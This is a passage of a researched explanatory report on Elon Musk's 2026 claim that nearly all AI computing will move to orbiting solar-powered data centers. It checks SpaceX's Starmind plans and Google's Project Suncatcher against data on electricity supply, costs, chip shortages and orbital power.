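# Elon Musk's September 2026 case for AI data centers in orbit

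## What Musk said in September 2026 and what he was backing

In late September 2026 Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, predicted that almost all of the world's computing will end up in space. He wrote this on X, the social network he controls, while sharing a video in which Travis Beals, a senior director at Google, talks about satellites that would carry Google's AI chips. SpaceX plans a similar but far larger network called Starmind, with up to one million satellites, each a small solar-powered data center.

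Musk wrote that the amount of computing in orbit "will obviously round up to 100% of all compute", using the industry's word for computing capacity. He did not say when this would happen. Open Magazine's *AI Data Centres in Space?* (2026) quotes the post and is time-stamped 9:18 a.m. on September 25 in India, so the post was up by the evening of September 24 in the United States.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that week that Project Suncatcher, the company's research project on AI computing in orbit, would start its first test in space days later, on October 1, the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported in *谷歌，准备升空* (2026). The test satellite has about as much computing power as one server on the ground. Google calls the project long-term research and wants to use the first mission to find out what breaks. The satellite launched on schedule on a SpaceX rocket. *Google launches Project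 Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) compares its size to a fridge. Google will experiment with it for a year, according to *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### What an orbital data center is

A data center on the ground is a building full of computer chips and the equipment that powers them, cools them and connects them to each other and to the internet. In AI data centers the chips are mostly GPUs, a market Nvidia dominates, or TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), which Google designs for itself. Training builds an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it, and a large model needs many thousands of chips working together for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and a single rack of chips can often handle a request on its own. An orbital data center is a satellite, or a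 group of satellites, that does this kind of work in space.

Ian Dahl, who directs satellite engineering at SpaceX, explained the idea in a company video in June 2026 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He said the chips themselves are small, and the harder engineering is supplying them with power and removing their waste heat. On a satellite, solar panels replace the grid connection, and a radiator, a panel that gives off heat as infrared light, replaces chillers and cooling water. Laser links to other satellites replace the fiber-optic cables, and Starlink, SpaceX's existing network of internet satellites, can send the results to the ground. There is no building, and there are no technicians to replace a failed chip.

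People in the industry measure compute by the power the chips draw, because electricity is the main constraint. Google's test satellite runs on about one kilowatt, which 字母榜 compares to a microwave oven or a hair dryer. AI1, SpaceX's first design for a Starmind satellite, would sustain 120 kilowatts, roughly what a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs draws. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Colossus, SpaceX's group of data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, provides about one gigawatt of compute. Matching that would take about 8,300 AI1 satellites.

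Both companies want to use low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. Musk spoke of altitudes of 600 to 800 kilometers. A satellite at that height normally passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit, and its solar panels stop producing power. Google would avoid this by using a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the Sun is almost always in view. According to Google, a panel in such an orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as the same panel on Earth.

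Google wants to fly its satellites in tight clusters because, even at the speed of light, signals between widely spaced satellites would take long enough to slow a shared job, while Musk has proposed a million satellites on polar orbits (Michigan Public, 2026). So when Musk shared Google's video, he was backing the general idea of solar-powered computing in orbit more than Google's particular design.

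### How Musk came to the idea

Musk was posting about AI satellites on X by autumn 2025, and Google announced Project Suncatcher that November. On Friday, January 30, 2026, SpaceX formally asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite systems, for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. Brandom (2026), in *Elon Musk is getting serious about orbital data centers*, admits that the filing could have passed for a joke. Fewer people took it as a joke after SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, the following Monday.

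In the merger announcement, Musk promised "near-constant solar power with little operating or maintenance costs". The blog post *SpaceX data centers* (2026) quotes this line, and the blogger's first reaction was to ask how anyone would maintain GPUs in orbit. Within three weeks of the filing, Musk told xAI's staff that the company would eventually need a factory on the moon to build AI satellites and a giant catapult to launch them, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. By early April he had shown a first sketch of a satellite, with solar arrays about 180 meters across.

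The June video is the fullest statement of the plan. In it, Musk presented the smaller AI1 design, about 70 meters across, and said SpaceX aimed to be launching compute at a rate of one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027, ten about a year later, and perhaps a hundred after that. He asked viewers to take the dates with a grain of salt and said they were not a promise. The timing suited SpaceX, which listed on the stock market later that month. *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* (Grush and Arroyo, 2026) describes the satellites as the project driving the listing.

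In August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a listed company, Musk forecast a trillion dollars of revenue in 2030 and robot factories on the moon, according to 极客视角派's *马斯克SpaceX五大预言* (2026). Later that month, SpaceX's plan to put Nvidia chips on its first computing satellites became public. The satellites could launch as early as the end of 2027, according to the Chinese financial reporter 李佳 in *谷歌“算力卫星”下周发射*. In September, SpaceX's chief operating officer, Gwynne Shotwell, told an audience that the company would deploy "supercompute in space" in 2027, the news agency 财联社 reported in *谷歌AI芯片即将上天！SpaceX能否助太空数据中心迈出关键一步？* (2026).

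SpaceX was more careful in a securities filing, for which it is legally answerable to investors. In the filing, which EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026) summarizes, the company said satellite deployment was possible as early as 2028, listed launch and radiation among the risks, and conceded that equipment in orbit would be difficult to repair or replace. That concession is hard to reconcile with the "little maintenance" of the merger announcement, unless SpaceX means to let broken satellites burn up and send replacements.

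### What he stands to gain

Musk has a large financial stake in the prediction. He runs SpaceX, which is listed on the Nasdaq, and is a major shareholder in it. According to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), SpaceX "has pinned the bulk of its future value on orbital data centers". In August Musk told employees that AI would make up 99% of the company's value within five years, as Terzo (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Employees 'AI Will be 99% The Value of SpaceX'*. Not all of that AI is orbital, but a rocket company has a large advantage over other AI companies in orbit and no obvious one on the ground.

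SpaceX's current revenue from AI computing comes from equipment on the ground. Google rents 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from the company for $920 million a month, about $11 billion a year, and Musk says it wants more (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also a customer. Fortune sees these contracts as a partial answer to critics who think SpaceX's market value depends on long-shot projects, because the contracts bring in billions from existing equipment while the company works on those projects.

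Google also has a financial interest in SpaceX. It rents SpaceX's computers and pays for launches on its rockets. Its parent company, Alphabet, held more than $82 billion of SpaceX shares at the start of October, according to 半导体产业纵横's *谷歌把AI芯片送上太空，算力争夺进入新阶段* (2026), which cites CNBC. So the best-known outside support for orbital computing comes from a company that profits if investors believe in SpaceX. The prediction may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to test it against calculations, where they exist, by people who own no part of either company.

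### The remark about crowding

People often repeat Musk's September prediction alongside his earlier claim that space is enormous and will not get crowded. The earliest source for that claim is the June video, which was public by June 8.

Later versions of this exchange changed its setting. The host was Dan Huot, who works for SpaceX. Huot remarked that Musk likes to point out that "space is in the name", and that even with a million satellites there would be "plenty of room to move around up there". Musk agreed. "It's not like space is going to get crowded," he said, and then, "Space is enormous." He explained that a satellite looks big in close-up but is too small to see next to the Earth. Huot then mentioned the roughly 10,000 Starlink satellites already in orbit, and Dahl gave a more practical reason for confidence. He said SpaceX is the only operator with experience of a constellation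 that large, so it knows how tightly it can pack satellites and still fly them safely.

Nobody in that conversation raised an objection to Musk. Yet on November 28 Gary Bolyer, who writes on Substack, posted the remark, saying that someone had asked Musk whether a million satellites would crowd the sky and that he had "flipped the whole question". Bolyer didn't say when Musk had made the remark. He revived it in response to the FCC's approval of Starmind three days earlier. *Elon Musk Can Now Put a MILLION AI Data Centers in Space* (FRANKBRILLJR, 2026) reports the approval and notes that no Starmind satellites were in orbit yet. A reader who saw the clip that week could easily have taken it for Musk's reply to the FCC's critics.

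Musk had made a shorter version of the point in February. When he announced the merger, he wrote that the only logical solution was to move such resource-hungry work to a place with vast power and space, and that "space is called 'space' for a reason". *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026) quotes the line. Of the statements that usually appear together as his case, only the one about 100% of compute dates from September. He had been making the arguments about power and room since the winter, months before he saw Google's video.

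### Power, cost and room

Musk's case rests on three claims: Earth lacks the electricity that AI will need, computing will be cheaper in orbit, and orbit has room for the satellites. He tends to run them together, but any of them could be true while the others are false. If power grids cannot keep up, a company might go to orbit even at a higher price, and if orbit is cheaper, it has a reason to go even without a shortage on Earth. Neither reason matters if a million satellites cannot fly without colliding.

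The claim about electricity has a short-term and a long-term form. In the short term, AI companies want to build data centers faster than utilities can connect them, and satellites would let the companies avoid waiting for new power plants. This argument appears in the securities filing, which says orbital computing could expand capacity beyond the limits of power on the ground.

Musk's long-term goal is much larger, and it probably explains the "obviously" in the September post. He likes to rank civilizations by the Kardashev scale, named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, which measures how much of the power of its planet, star or galaxy a civilization uses. In the June video he set a goal of using one millionth of the Sun's output. By his figure, the Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so his goal is some 2,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the planet.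 Even if solar panels covered every continent and ocean, the ground would supply about 0.05% of the total, and space's share would indeed round up to 100%.

That arithmetic is sound, but the argument is circular. Almost all computing moves off the Earth *if* humanity's use of power grows until the Earth's share is negligible. That doesn't show what an AI company short of electricity in 2028 should do, so the short-term claim needs separate evidence.

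Starmind would fall far short of the September prediction. Its million satellites would generate about 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica. For orbit's share to round to 100%, it must hold at least 99.5% of all compute, so only about 0.6 gigawatts could remain on the ground. SpaceX's own site around Memphis is already bigger than that. Musk may have meant "nearly all", but the finished constellation would not make even that true while companies keep building on the ground. Fortune puts projected spending there at more than $5 trillion by the end of the decade.

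Musk's cost claim is the easiest to check because he gave it a deadline. Early in 2026, he told employees that in two to three years AI computing would be cheaper in space than in data centers on Earth, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk’s Orbital Data Centers Are Staggeringly Huge*. 财联社 reports that he applied the same deadline to training in particular, which is a bolder claim because training depends most on fast links between chips.

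The planned constellation of a million satellites would be about 70 times the number of active satellites in orbit when SpaceX applied to the FCC. Scientific American put that number at about 14,000, of which more than 9,000 were SpaceX's. Musk is right that satellites are tiny compared with the Earth, but that may not answer the concern about crowding, because satellites in low orbit cross each other's paths at several kilometers per second and the useful orbits occupy a small part of the available space.

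### From "100%" to "five nines"

Over the next six weeks Musk made the prediction more definite and more extreme. *全球首富马斯克预言：2029年太空AI算力将远超地面算力* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he posted on October 31 that the AI and cloud computing capacity deployed to low Earth orbit in 2029 would far exceed capacity on the ground. The wording seems to refer to capacity added that year, not to all capacity in operation.

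Even on that reading it goes beyond the June targets. If SpaceX hit them all, its launch rate would climb from ten gigawatts a year at the end of 2028 to a hundred at the end of 2029. With steady growth in between, it would launch about 40 gigawatts during 2029. Musk said in the same video that the chip industry seemed to be heading for around 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year. If the industry gets there by 2029, well under half of the new chips would go to orbit. For far more to go to orbit than to the ground, SpaceX would have to beat a schedule that Musk called a best guess, or chip production would have to fall short of what he expected.

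On the November 4 episode of the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, host Patrick O'Shaughnessy repeated a story he had heard about Google co-founder Larry Page. Asked what portion of computing would take place in space, Page supposedly answered "five nines", engineers' shorthand for 99.999%. Musk replied on X on November 8 that Page "has made many accurate predictions and this is one of them".

The evidence for this story is weak. O'Shaughnessy did not say that he had heard it from Page, and EconoTimes notes that no statement from Page supports it, so Page's exact words, what he meant by compute and any timetable are unknown. IBTimes UK's *'This Is One of Them'* (2026) also calls the prediction secondhand. The story adds Page's name to what Musk had already said, but no new evidence about the future of computing.

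The five-nines figure does show how strong a claim Musk is willing to make. A share that rounds to 100% leaves at most one part in 200 on the ground, while five nines leaves one part in 100,000. If the site around Memphis were the only data center left on Earth, five nines would require about 100,000 gigawatts of compute in orbit, more than 800 Starminds. In August, Musk had predicted that factories on the moon would build the same amount of AI compute, 100 terawatts.

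## Electricity on Earth as the stated reason

Musk's short-term claim about electricity is the one an AI company would act on in the next few years. He argued it at greatest length in February 2026, when John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said that factories are raising their output of AI chips almost exponentially, while electricity output is rising quickly in China but hardly at all elsewhere. He argued that companies outside China will therefore soon own more chips than they can power. Musk expected large clusters to reach that point "towards the end of this year", with chips piling up unused. In orbit, each satellite would have its own power supply.

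Collison and Patel kept asking why companies couldn't just build more power plants, and Musk raised an obstacle to each suggestion. He said a utility takes a year just to study a request for a large grid connection. A company can build its own gas plant, but the turbine makers had sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. Solar panels face US import tariffs of several hundred percent, American factories make few of them, and nobody would get the permits to cover Nevada with them. His own company, xAI, had run into permit trouble in Tennessee with the turbines for its second Memphis data center, so it built the power plant just across the border in Mississippi and ran power lines back.

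He also said that newcomers underestimate how much power a data center needs because they multiply the draw of one chip by the number of chips. The operator must add networking, storage and ordinary processors, then about 40% for cooling in the hottest hour of the year in Memphis, then another 20–25% so that it can shut down generators for servicing. He estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need roughly a gigawatt of generating capacity. This is consistent with *To Boldly Go*, an analysis by Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts a rack of 72 such chips at 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 330,000 chips draw about 640 megawatts, and adding 40% and then 20% gives 1.08 gigawatts.

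### How flat is flat?

World electricity demand rose by 849 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, and China accounted for 503 TWh of the increase, according to Switchgear Magazine's summary of Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Demand in the rest of the world rose by 346 TWh, or about 1.7%. Musk allowed for "a slight increase" outside China, which is fair in percentage terms.

The 346 TWh increase outside China is large in absolute terms. One gigawatt of equipment running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so the increase could power almost 40 gigawatts. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts data centers' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17%, or about 70 TWh, from the year before. Countries outside China therefore added about five times as much electricity as was needed for the growth in data center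 use worldwide, including in China. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* reports much higher figures from the Energy Institute, an industry body, which puts data center use at 788 TWh and its growth at 130 TWh. Even on that count, the increase in electricity outside China was more than twice as large as the growth in data center use.

Flat output also doesn't prove that output can't grow. Power companies generate what their customers use, and in rich countries customers went for years without using much more. Demand is now picking up. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% worldwide in 2026, with 5.5% in China, 7% in India and close to 2% in both the United States and the European Union. American developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2026, according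 to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). (The EIA is the US Energy Information Administration, a government statistics agency.)

Capacity is a plant's maximum output, though, and solar and wind farms average far less. The EIA's forecasts of actual generation are more modest and give Musk his best statistical support. EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reports that the EIA expects American output to rise by 2.7% in 2026 and only 1.2% in 2027. The 2027 increase for the entire country would run about six gigawatts of equipment around the clock. SpaceX alone wants to add more than twice that much compute that year. The comparison is a little unfair, since a data center that opens in December barely affects the year's total, and the EIA's figure for the power sector may miss turbines that companies install for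 their own use. Still, utilities alone seem unlikely to supply AI companies as fast as those companies want.

The IEA projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. It says bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing have made faster growth before then less likely.

### The chips ran short first

Musk's forecast for the end of 2026 looks wrong. By June, Nishball and colleagues were reporting that the industry had moved from a shortage of power to a shortage of chips. They expected data center capacity to exceed what the available chips could fill in 2027, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, could not keep up. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Large cloud companies would spend even more if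 they could buy the chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*.

Construction does run late. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, lists shortages of equipment and labor and delays with permits. Several news outlets claimed that half of the American data centers due in 2026 had fallen through, but SemiAnalysis replied that its year-end forecasts had changed in six months by only about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for rented ones.

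In the interview, Musk expected electricity to be the limit for the next three or four years and chips to become the limit after that. The order matters to his case because a power shortage on Earth is a reason to put data centers in orbit, whereas a chip shortage would hold back an orbital data center just as much as one in Memphis.

### Grid, turbines and neighbors

Musk understated the delays in connecting to the grid. He complained of a year-long study, but Nishball and colleagues report waits of five to seven years for a connection in the United States, with the longest in northern Virginia, the main American data center region. They also estimate that the regional grids' spare supply, beyond peak demand and required reserves, fell from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025. They expect it to turn negative in 2027 and reach a deficit of about 40 gigawatts by 2030. PJM, the grid operator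 for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. Its auction for 2028–29 already fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what it needs for reliable service, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026).

The queues for grid connections exaggerate demand, because developers request more connections than they will use. Few people expect all 140 of the data centers proposed in Britain to open. Together they could need 50 gigawatts, five more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

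Data centers usually get around the queue for grid power by burning gas on site. But worldwide orders for gas turbines jumped by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that a company placing a new order will get power any sooner than it would from the grid. The IEA also calculates that a site without a grid connection must build 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, a wider margin than Musk's 20–25%. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects in the United States. The IEA still expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

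In the five months after Musk told Patel that turbines had sold out through 2030, SpaceX more than doubled its supply at one site. Its plant in Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July, and from about 0.5 gigawatts to more than 1.2, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). This was possible partly because the longest waits are for large utility turbines, and a data center can also run on small truck-mounted turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 30 suppliers of such equipment. Former bitcoin mines, which already have grid connections, should provide another five gigawatts or so by the end of 2027.

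Local opposition is harder to measure and may prove harder to overcome. The IEA notes that communities are pushing back over electricity prices and the environment. Some places have imposed moratoria on data centers, and lawsuits now challenge these as unconstitutional, according to a headline in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*. Musk is trying to buy hundreds of homes near the Memphis sites, partly to quiet noise complaints and partly to house construction workers. A company with SpaceX's money can sometimes buy out its neighbors, but not at every site.

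### Price and availability

Patel opened the interview by objecting that energy is only 10–15% of the total cost of owning a data center. He said most of the rest is GPUs, which a company must buy wherever it puts them and can't easily repair in orbit. In *Notes on space GPUs*, his blog post about the interview, he put energy at about 15% of the cost and chips at about 70%.

If Musk is right and orbit makes energy free, the total cost falls from 100 to 85. An 18% increase in all other costs (15 divided by 85) would cancel that saving. If energy is 10% of the cost, an 11% increase is enough. Launch, radiators and chips that nobody can replace could easily add that much.

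Musk answered, "The availability of energy is the issue." Patel's percentage doesn't refute this, because Patel was comparing costs for a company that can buy power in either place. Musk was describing a company that can't get power on Earth by the date it needs it, at any price. For that company, the alternative to an expensive orbital data center is leaving its chips idle.

Energy's small share of the total cost even helps Musk's case. Nishball and colleagues report that large AI cloud contracts bring in about $12–13 million a year per megawatt. At $150 per megawatt-hour, a high price for the US, a year of electricity costs about $1.3 million per megawatt. A buyer could therefore pay double for power with little effect on its finances, and would pay a lot to get it sooner. Nishball and colleagues estimate that getting 200 megawatts six months early is worth $400–500 million.

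But buyers who will pay almost anything for power also attract sellers on Earth. Nishball and colleagues compare the situation to the old theory of "peak oil", which held that the world was about to run out of extractable oil. Instead, prices rose and drillers went after deposits that had been too expensive before. They estimate that the building and power equipment for a data center cost $12–15 million per megawatt if it connects to the grid and $15–20 million if it generates its own power. Paying for new transformer and turbine factories as well would push the cost above $20 million. They argue that companies would have to exhaust all these options before orbit became the better choice. Musk's reply therefore works only if paying more can't get companies power faster on Earth, but it did in Southaven.

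A few minutes later, Musk also moved from availability to price, predicting that within 36 months space would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI". Patel's objection applies fully to that claim.

### SpaceX builds on the ground

In the same interview, Musk said of AI companies that "you won't be able to scale on the ground". But six months later, on SpaceX's August earnings call, he said the company planned to add six to eight gigawatts of data centers on Earth in 2027 as a "conservative" target, and possibly more than ten. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute in the second quarter of 2026 and expected more than two by the end of the year. Musk aimed for 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027 but thought 15 more likely after delays, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026).

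By November the plan had grown. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX expects about 13 gigawatts in 2027, with 3.6 already under construction, and compares the total to everything Google has built since 1999. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer.) One building in Memphis should reach 450–500 megawatts about five months after its walls started to go up, and SpaceX is putting up others at Starbase, its rocket factory and launch site in Texas.

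The plan may well slip. Only a little over a quarter of it was under construction in early November, and Knuhtsen and colleagues could identify power for about eight gigawatts. They write that SpaceX now builds so fast that it often finds the electricity during construction. SemiAnalysis also has a reputation to defend, because it sells its forecasts to investors and had backed this one early. If the IEA's projection for 2030 is right, the combined average draw of the world's data centers will grow by only about 11 gigawatts a year. Either that projection is too low, or many of the announced projects, perhaps including some of SpaceX's, will be finished late or never.

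Even half the plan would far exceed what SpaceX intends to do in orbit over the same period. Musk's June target was to reach a launch rate of one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027. Matching the 13 gigawatts on the ground would take about 108,000 AI1 satellites.

The orbital plan could still be sincere, since SpaceX can't put data centers in orbit yet and customers are paying for compute now. Musk also told Patel that a power shortage would favor xAI because it could switch on chips faster than its rivals. But the building program contradicts the strong claim that data centers on Earth can't scale. It fits the weaker claim that AI companies must increasingly supply their own power and that few can do it quickly.

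### One gigawatt from sunlight

Collison asked why Musk didn't simply build his own solar farms in Texas or Nevada. A gigawatt of compute running around the clock uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. Patel assumes that panels on the ground average 25% of their maximum output because of night, clouds and low sun, so the site would need four gigawatts of panels. He estimates that they would cover about 30 square miles. A commenter on his post estimated 45 square miles.

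The same reader counted about eight useful hours of sun a day. Batteries must supply power for the other 16 hours, which takes 16 GWh of storage. For comparison, SpaceX is installing 5.9 GWh at its second Memphis data center, which could make that the largest battery site in the world.

Cooling comes on top. Musk's 40% is for the hottest hour of the year, so using it all year round gives an upper limit:

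| To run 1 GW of compute | Chips only | With 40% for cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 4 GW | 5.6 GW |
| Land, by Patel's estimate | 30 square miles | 42 square miles |
| Batteries for one night | 16 GWh | 22 GWh |

This powers the site through an ordinary night. A week of clouds or a run of short winter days would require more panels and batteries, or gas turbines as backup.

Musk said that Chinese solar cells cost about 25 to 30 cents per watt. At that price, cells for the larger version would cost about $1.5 billion. Batteries would add about $4.5 billion at an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, which is probably high. A 300% tariff on the cells would raise the total from about $6 billion to about $10.5 billion, excluding land, frames and installation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI data center costs about $50 billion to build, including chips. Solar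 power would be a large expense in that budget, but it would not make the project impossible.

Speed is the harder part. The EIA expects American power companies to install more than 26 gigawatts of batteries in 2027 (Walton, 2026, *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*). If each battery holds four hours of output, as many grid batteries do, they would store just over 100 GWh, enough for four or five of these sites if the sites took all of them. Panels could become less scarce, partly because of Musk's own companies. He said that SpaceX and Tesla are each working toward making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year, and one such program could supply about 18 of these sites annually. The same cells would generate several times as much electricity in orbit, which is the main technical attraction of putting data centers there.

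Musk largely conceded Collison's point. "I do think scaling solar on Earth is a good way to go," he said, adding that finding land, getting permits and pairing the panels with batteries takes time.

### Quantity or speed

Whether the Earth is short of electricity in total, or only slow to deliver it, depends on how much compute is needed. The figures below assume that the chips run all year, and they exclude cooling. The land estimates are from Patel and his reader.

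| Compute | Electricity per year | Share of US generation in 2026 | Share of world demand in 2025 | Land for solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 88 TWh | 2% | 0.3% | 300–450 square miles |
| 100 GW | 876 TWh | 20% | 3% | 3,000–4,500 square miles |
| 1 TW (1,000 GW) | 8,760 TWh | 200% | 28% | 30,000–45,000 square miles |

At ten gigawatts, the only limit is how soon a company can get power in a particular place. The world has plenty of power, but a company may not get it in northern Virginia before 2033. It can build elsewhere, bring its own turbines or wait.

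A hundred gigawatts of constant demand, or 876 TWh a year, is more serious. American generation should grow by about 115 TWh in 2026. At that pace, the country would need seven or eight years to add enough, even if data centers took all of the growth. It looks easier worldwide, where the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that output from renewables alone will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year. Nishball and colleagues think data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030 if companies use every source of power they can find. Their estimate is optimistic, far above what the IEA's central projection implies.

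SpaceX aims to launch a hundred gigawatts of compute every year. Matching that on the ground would take almost all of the world's annual growth in renewable power, which electric cars, air conditioning and factories also need. At that rate, Musk's argument about power becomes strong, but the objection about chips does too, because by SemiAnalysis' figures, that much compute would take about twice TSMC's entire present output each year.

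Earth has enough land and sunlight to supply even a terawatt. Patel's 30,000 square miles are about 1% of the United States, or roughly the area of South Carolina, and the planet receives more than 100,000 terawatts of sunlight. Earth's total supply would become the limit only at the scale of Musk's Kardashev goal. Patel agrees with Musk that computing would then have to move to space, but doesn't know whether that will happen in 2030, 2040 or 2050.

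Before then, a lack of power would push most computing off the planet only if chip factories multiplied their output while solar farms, batteries and turbines all failed to keep pace. Patel finds this unlikely because chip factories are the most complicated of these to build. SemiAnalysis has modeled this case as the "Elon Musk scenario", in which data center construction on the ground peaks in 2028, then stays low for decades while chip output keeps climbing. If that happens, the cause is more likely to be permits and local opposition than a lack of land or sunlight.

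## Solar power in orbit and the AI1 satellite

A square meter facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts just above the atmosphere, compared with about 1,000 on the ground under a clear sky with the Sun high. The larger advantage of orbit is more hours of sunlight, because clouds never block the Sun and a satellite in the right orbit has almost no night.

### From sunlight to chips

Ordinary silicon cells turn 20–22% of sunlight into electricity, or about 270–300 of the 1,361 watts per square meter. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Project Suncatcher, subtracts 10% of that for the gaps between cells, which leaves 269 watts per square meter with 22% cells. It estimates by this method that a Starlink V2 Mini satellite generates about 28 kilowatts from 105 square meters of solar panels.

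The wires, and the electronics that keep the cells at their most productive voltage, have resistance, so they lose more power before it reaches the chips. Heat also makes the cells less efficient, and in a vacuum there is no air to cool them. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* that the thin-film panels in their design would settle at about 90°C.

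Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study from a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, estimates these losses from the specifications of the larger Starlink V3. That satellite gets 50.4 kilowatts from 257 square meters, or 196 watts per square meter. If its cells are 20% efficient, as Forethought assumes, about 28% of their output is lost, including losses from the gaps.

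Musk assumed 250 watts per square meter for AI1 and expected to improve on it. His figure is 28% more than Starlink V3 achieves, although Dahl said AI1 would use V3's solar technology. SpaceX may be planning to use better cells, or Musk may have left out some of the losses.

Radiation then wears the cells down. Builders of traditional spacecraft pay $50–100 per watt for layered cells that resist radiation well. The Chinese satellite Gaofen-3 lost about 0.18% of its power a year. Starlink uses ordinary silicon cells at $0.20–0.50 per watt, which Forethought assumes lose 8% a year. At that rate, an array would deliver 66% of its original power after five years, so an operator who wants full power to the end would have to launch about 1.5 times as many panels. The 8% is uncertain, since some small satellites with very little protective glass lost 10–15% in their first six months.

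Aging solar panels are less of a problem because the chips fail too. At the failure rate Forethought assumes, about 9% a year, only 62% of the chips would still work after five years, so demand for power would shrink about as fast as the supply.

### The dawn-dusk orbit

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit keeps the Sun in view by following the line between day and night. An orbit normally keeps its orientation relative to the stars while the Earth travels around the Sun, so a satellite that followed this line in March would cross the noon and midnight sides of the planet by June. The gravity of the Earth's equatorial bulge can prevent this by slowly turning the plane of the orbit. At an altitude of 600–800 kilometers and a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane turns once a year and keeps pace with the Sun, which makes the orbit sun-synchronous.

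On its web page for *Starmind*, SpaceX promises continuous solar power in a sun-synchronous orbit, but only some sun-synchronous orbits provide it. A satellite in such an orbit crosses the equator at the same local time on every pass. If that time is noon, the satellite spends more than a third of each orbit at these heights in the dark. For nearly constant light, it has to cross around dawn and dusk.

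Even a dawn-dusk orbit has a season of eclipses at the heights Musk named. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes the orbit as perpendicular to the line from the Earth to the Sun throughout the year, but the tilts of the Earth's axis and the orbit can together put it more than 30 degrees off. At 600–800 kilometers, eclipses occur for two and a half to three months around one solstice and last up to 17–21 minutes per orbit. Over a year the satellite loses 3–4% of the light, close to the 5% that Forethought allows. Bargatin and colleagues would avoid eclipses by flying at about 1,600 kilometers, where radiation is stronger.

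Batteries have to supply power during an eclipse. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists this requirement among the limits that better operations can't remove, because the energy needed is the power multiplied by the length of the eclipse. Supplying 120 kilowatts for 21 minutes takes 42 kilowatt-hours, about the capacity of a small electric car's battery. The operator could also slow the chips down during the eclipse.

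SpaceX's January application to the FCC covers altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometers and includes orbits tilted only 30 degrees to the equator. A satellite in one of these low-tilt orbits passes through the Earth's shadow on practically every orbit, for up to about 35 minutes. At 600 kilometers, it would need about 70 kilowatt-hours of usable battery storage to run 120 kilowatts of chips without a break. Its panels would have to generate about 190 kilowatts in sunlight to run the chips and recharge the batteries. Forethought estimates that batteries in such orbits go through roughly 30,000 charge cycles in five years. SpaceX may want these orbits anyway because the dawn-dusk orbits form one narrow band around the planet.

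### Five times or eight times

In his February interview with Collison and Patel, Musk said that a solar panel produces about five times as much power in space as on the ground. Google says it produces up to eight times as much. The estimates differ mostly because Musk and Google assume different locations for the panel on the ground.

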